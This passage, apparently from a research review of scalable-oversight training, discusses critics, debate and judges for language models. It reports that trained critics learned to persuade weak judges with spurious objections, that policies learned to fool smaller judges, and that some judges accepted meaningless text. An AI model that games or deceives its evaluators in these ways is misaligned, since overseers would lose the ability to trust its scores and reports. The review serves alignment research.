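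Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same danger in concurrent experiments. According to Kenton and colleagues, a Qwen3 policy trained on competition mathematics became more accurate, but its critic learned to persuade a weaker judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the policy could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems for their own study instead.

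If a critic's false objections lower the score of every solution to a problem by the same amount, better solutions still score higher than the others, so accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. If the critic wins every time, all the scores are zero, which would stop progress but would not by itself explain the collapse that Brown-Cohen and Kenton report.

They argue that false critiques are acceptable if they lead to better solutions, since developers would deploy only the policy's first answer. But a judge that a critic can fool is also less likely to identify a correct critique.

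### Does the critic need training?

Critics can improve a judge's verdicts without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges that read only the solver's defense of its answer with judges that also read a critique, using programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. The critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer, improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as it did without the critique.

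The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A developer could test both conditions before training. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n to imitate training against a critic. On programming problems and formal proofs, choosing the solutions a judge scored highest reduced accuracy as n grew, and adding a critic countered the decline. Selecting the most effective of many critiques gave no significant further gain. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the judge gave its verdict without reasoning.

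This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that frozen critics did no better than no critic. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Best-of-n can select only from solutions the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can gradually train the policy to withstand a frozen critic. If so, a critic may need to keep training alongside the policy, as it did in their main experiment.

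### Reasoning without a decisive final answer

A commit-first judge checks the answer but not the method. The solution that reduces 16/64 by crossing out the sixes would pass, because its answer of 1/4 matches the judge's. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, there may be no answer to match. Gozel excludes three judge configurations from the audit because committing to an answer has no clear meaning for subjective tasks. A judge could write its own response and compare the two loosely, but that comparison is another judgment that a policy can exploit. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, some judges accepted meaningless text even when they were given the correct answer.

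Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests, and leaves this to future work. Committing to a rubric would stop a judge from adjusting its standards to suit a response. But the rubric judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments already used criteria written in advance, and a judge committed to a rubric would, like them, reward whatever its criteria fail to exclude.

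A critic is easier to extend to such tasks, since it can object to an invalid step or an unsupported claim without knowing the right answer. Judging reasoning could in some ways be easier than the task Kenton and colleagues set, where the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. If the critic in that task pointed out that crossing out the sixes is invalid, the judge would still have to work out that 1/4 happens to be right, and then rule against the critic. A judge of reasoning could reject the solution once it had confirmed the error.

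But their experiment cannot show whether this would work, because they rewarded and measured only final answers. Kenton and colleagues also warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when no fact can settle the question. A critic can object to almost any essay, so winning the judge's vote may depend little on finding a real flaw.

For tasks without answer keys, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and using a stronger, held-out judge as the gold standard. That would be practical, but Zhou's 14B judge and Liu and colleagues' gpt-oss-120b both gave higher scores to policies that had learned to fool smaller judges. A more convincing test would train one policy with a critic and one without, under the same optimization pressure, and have experts check the reasoning of both without knowing which was which.
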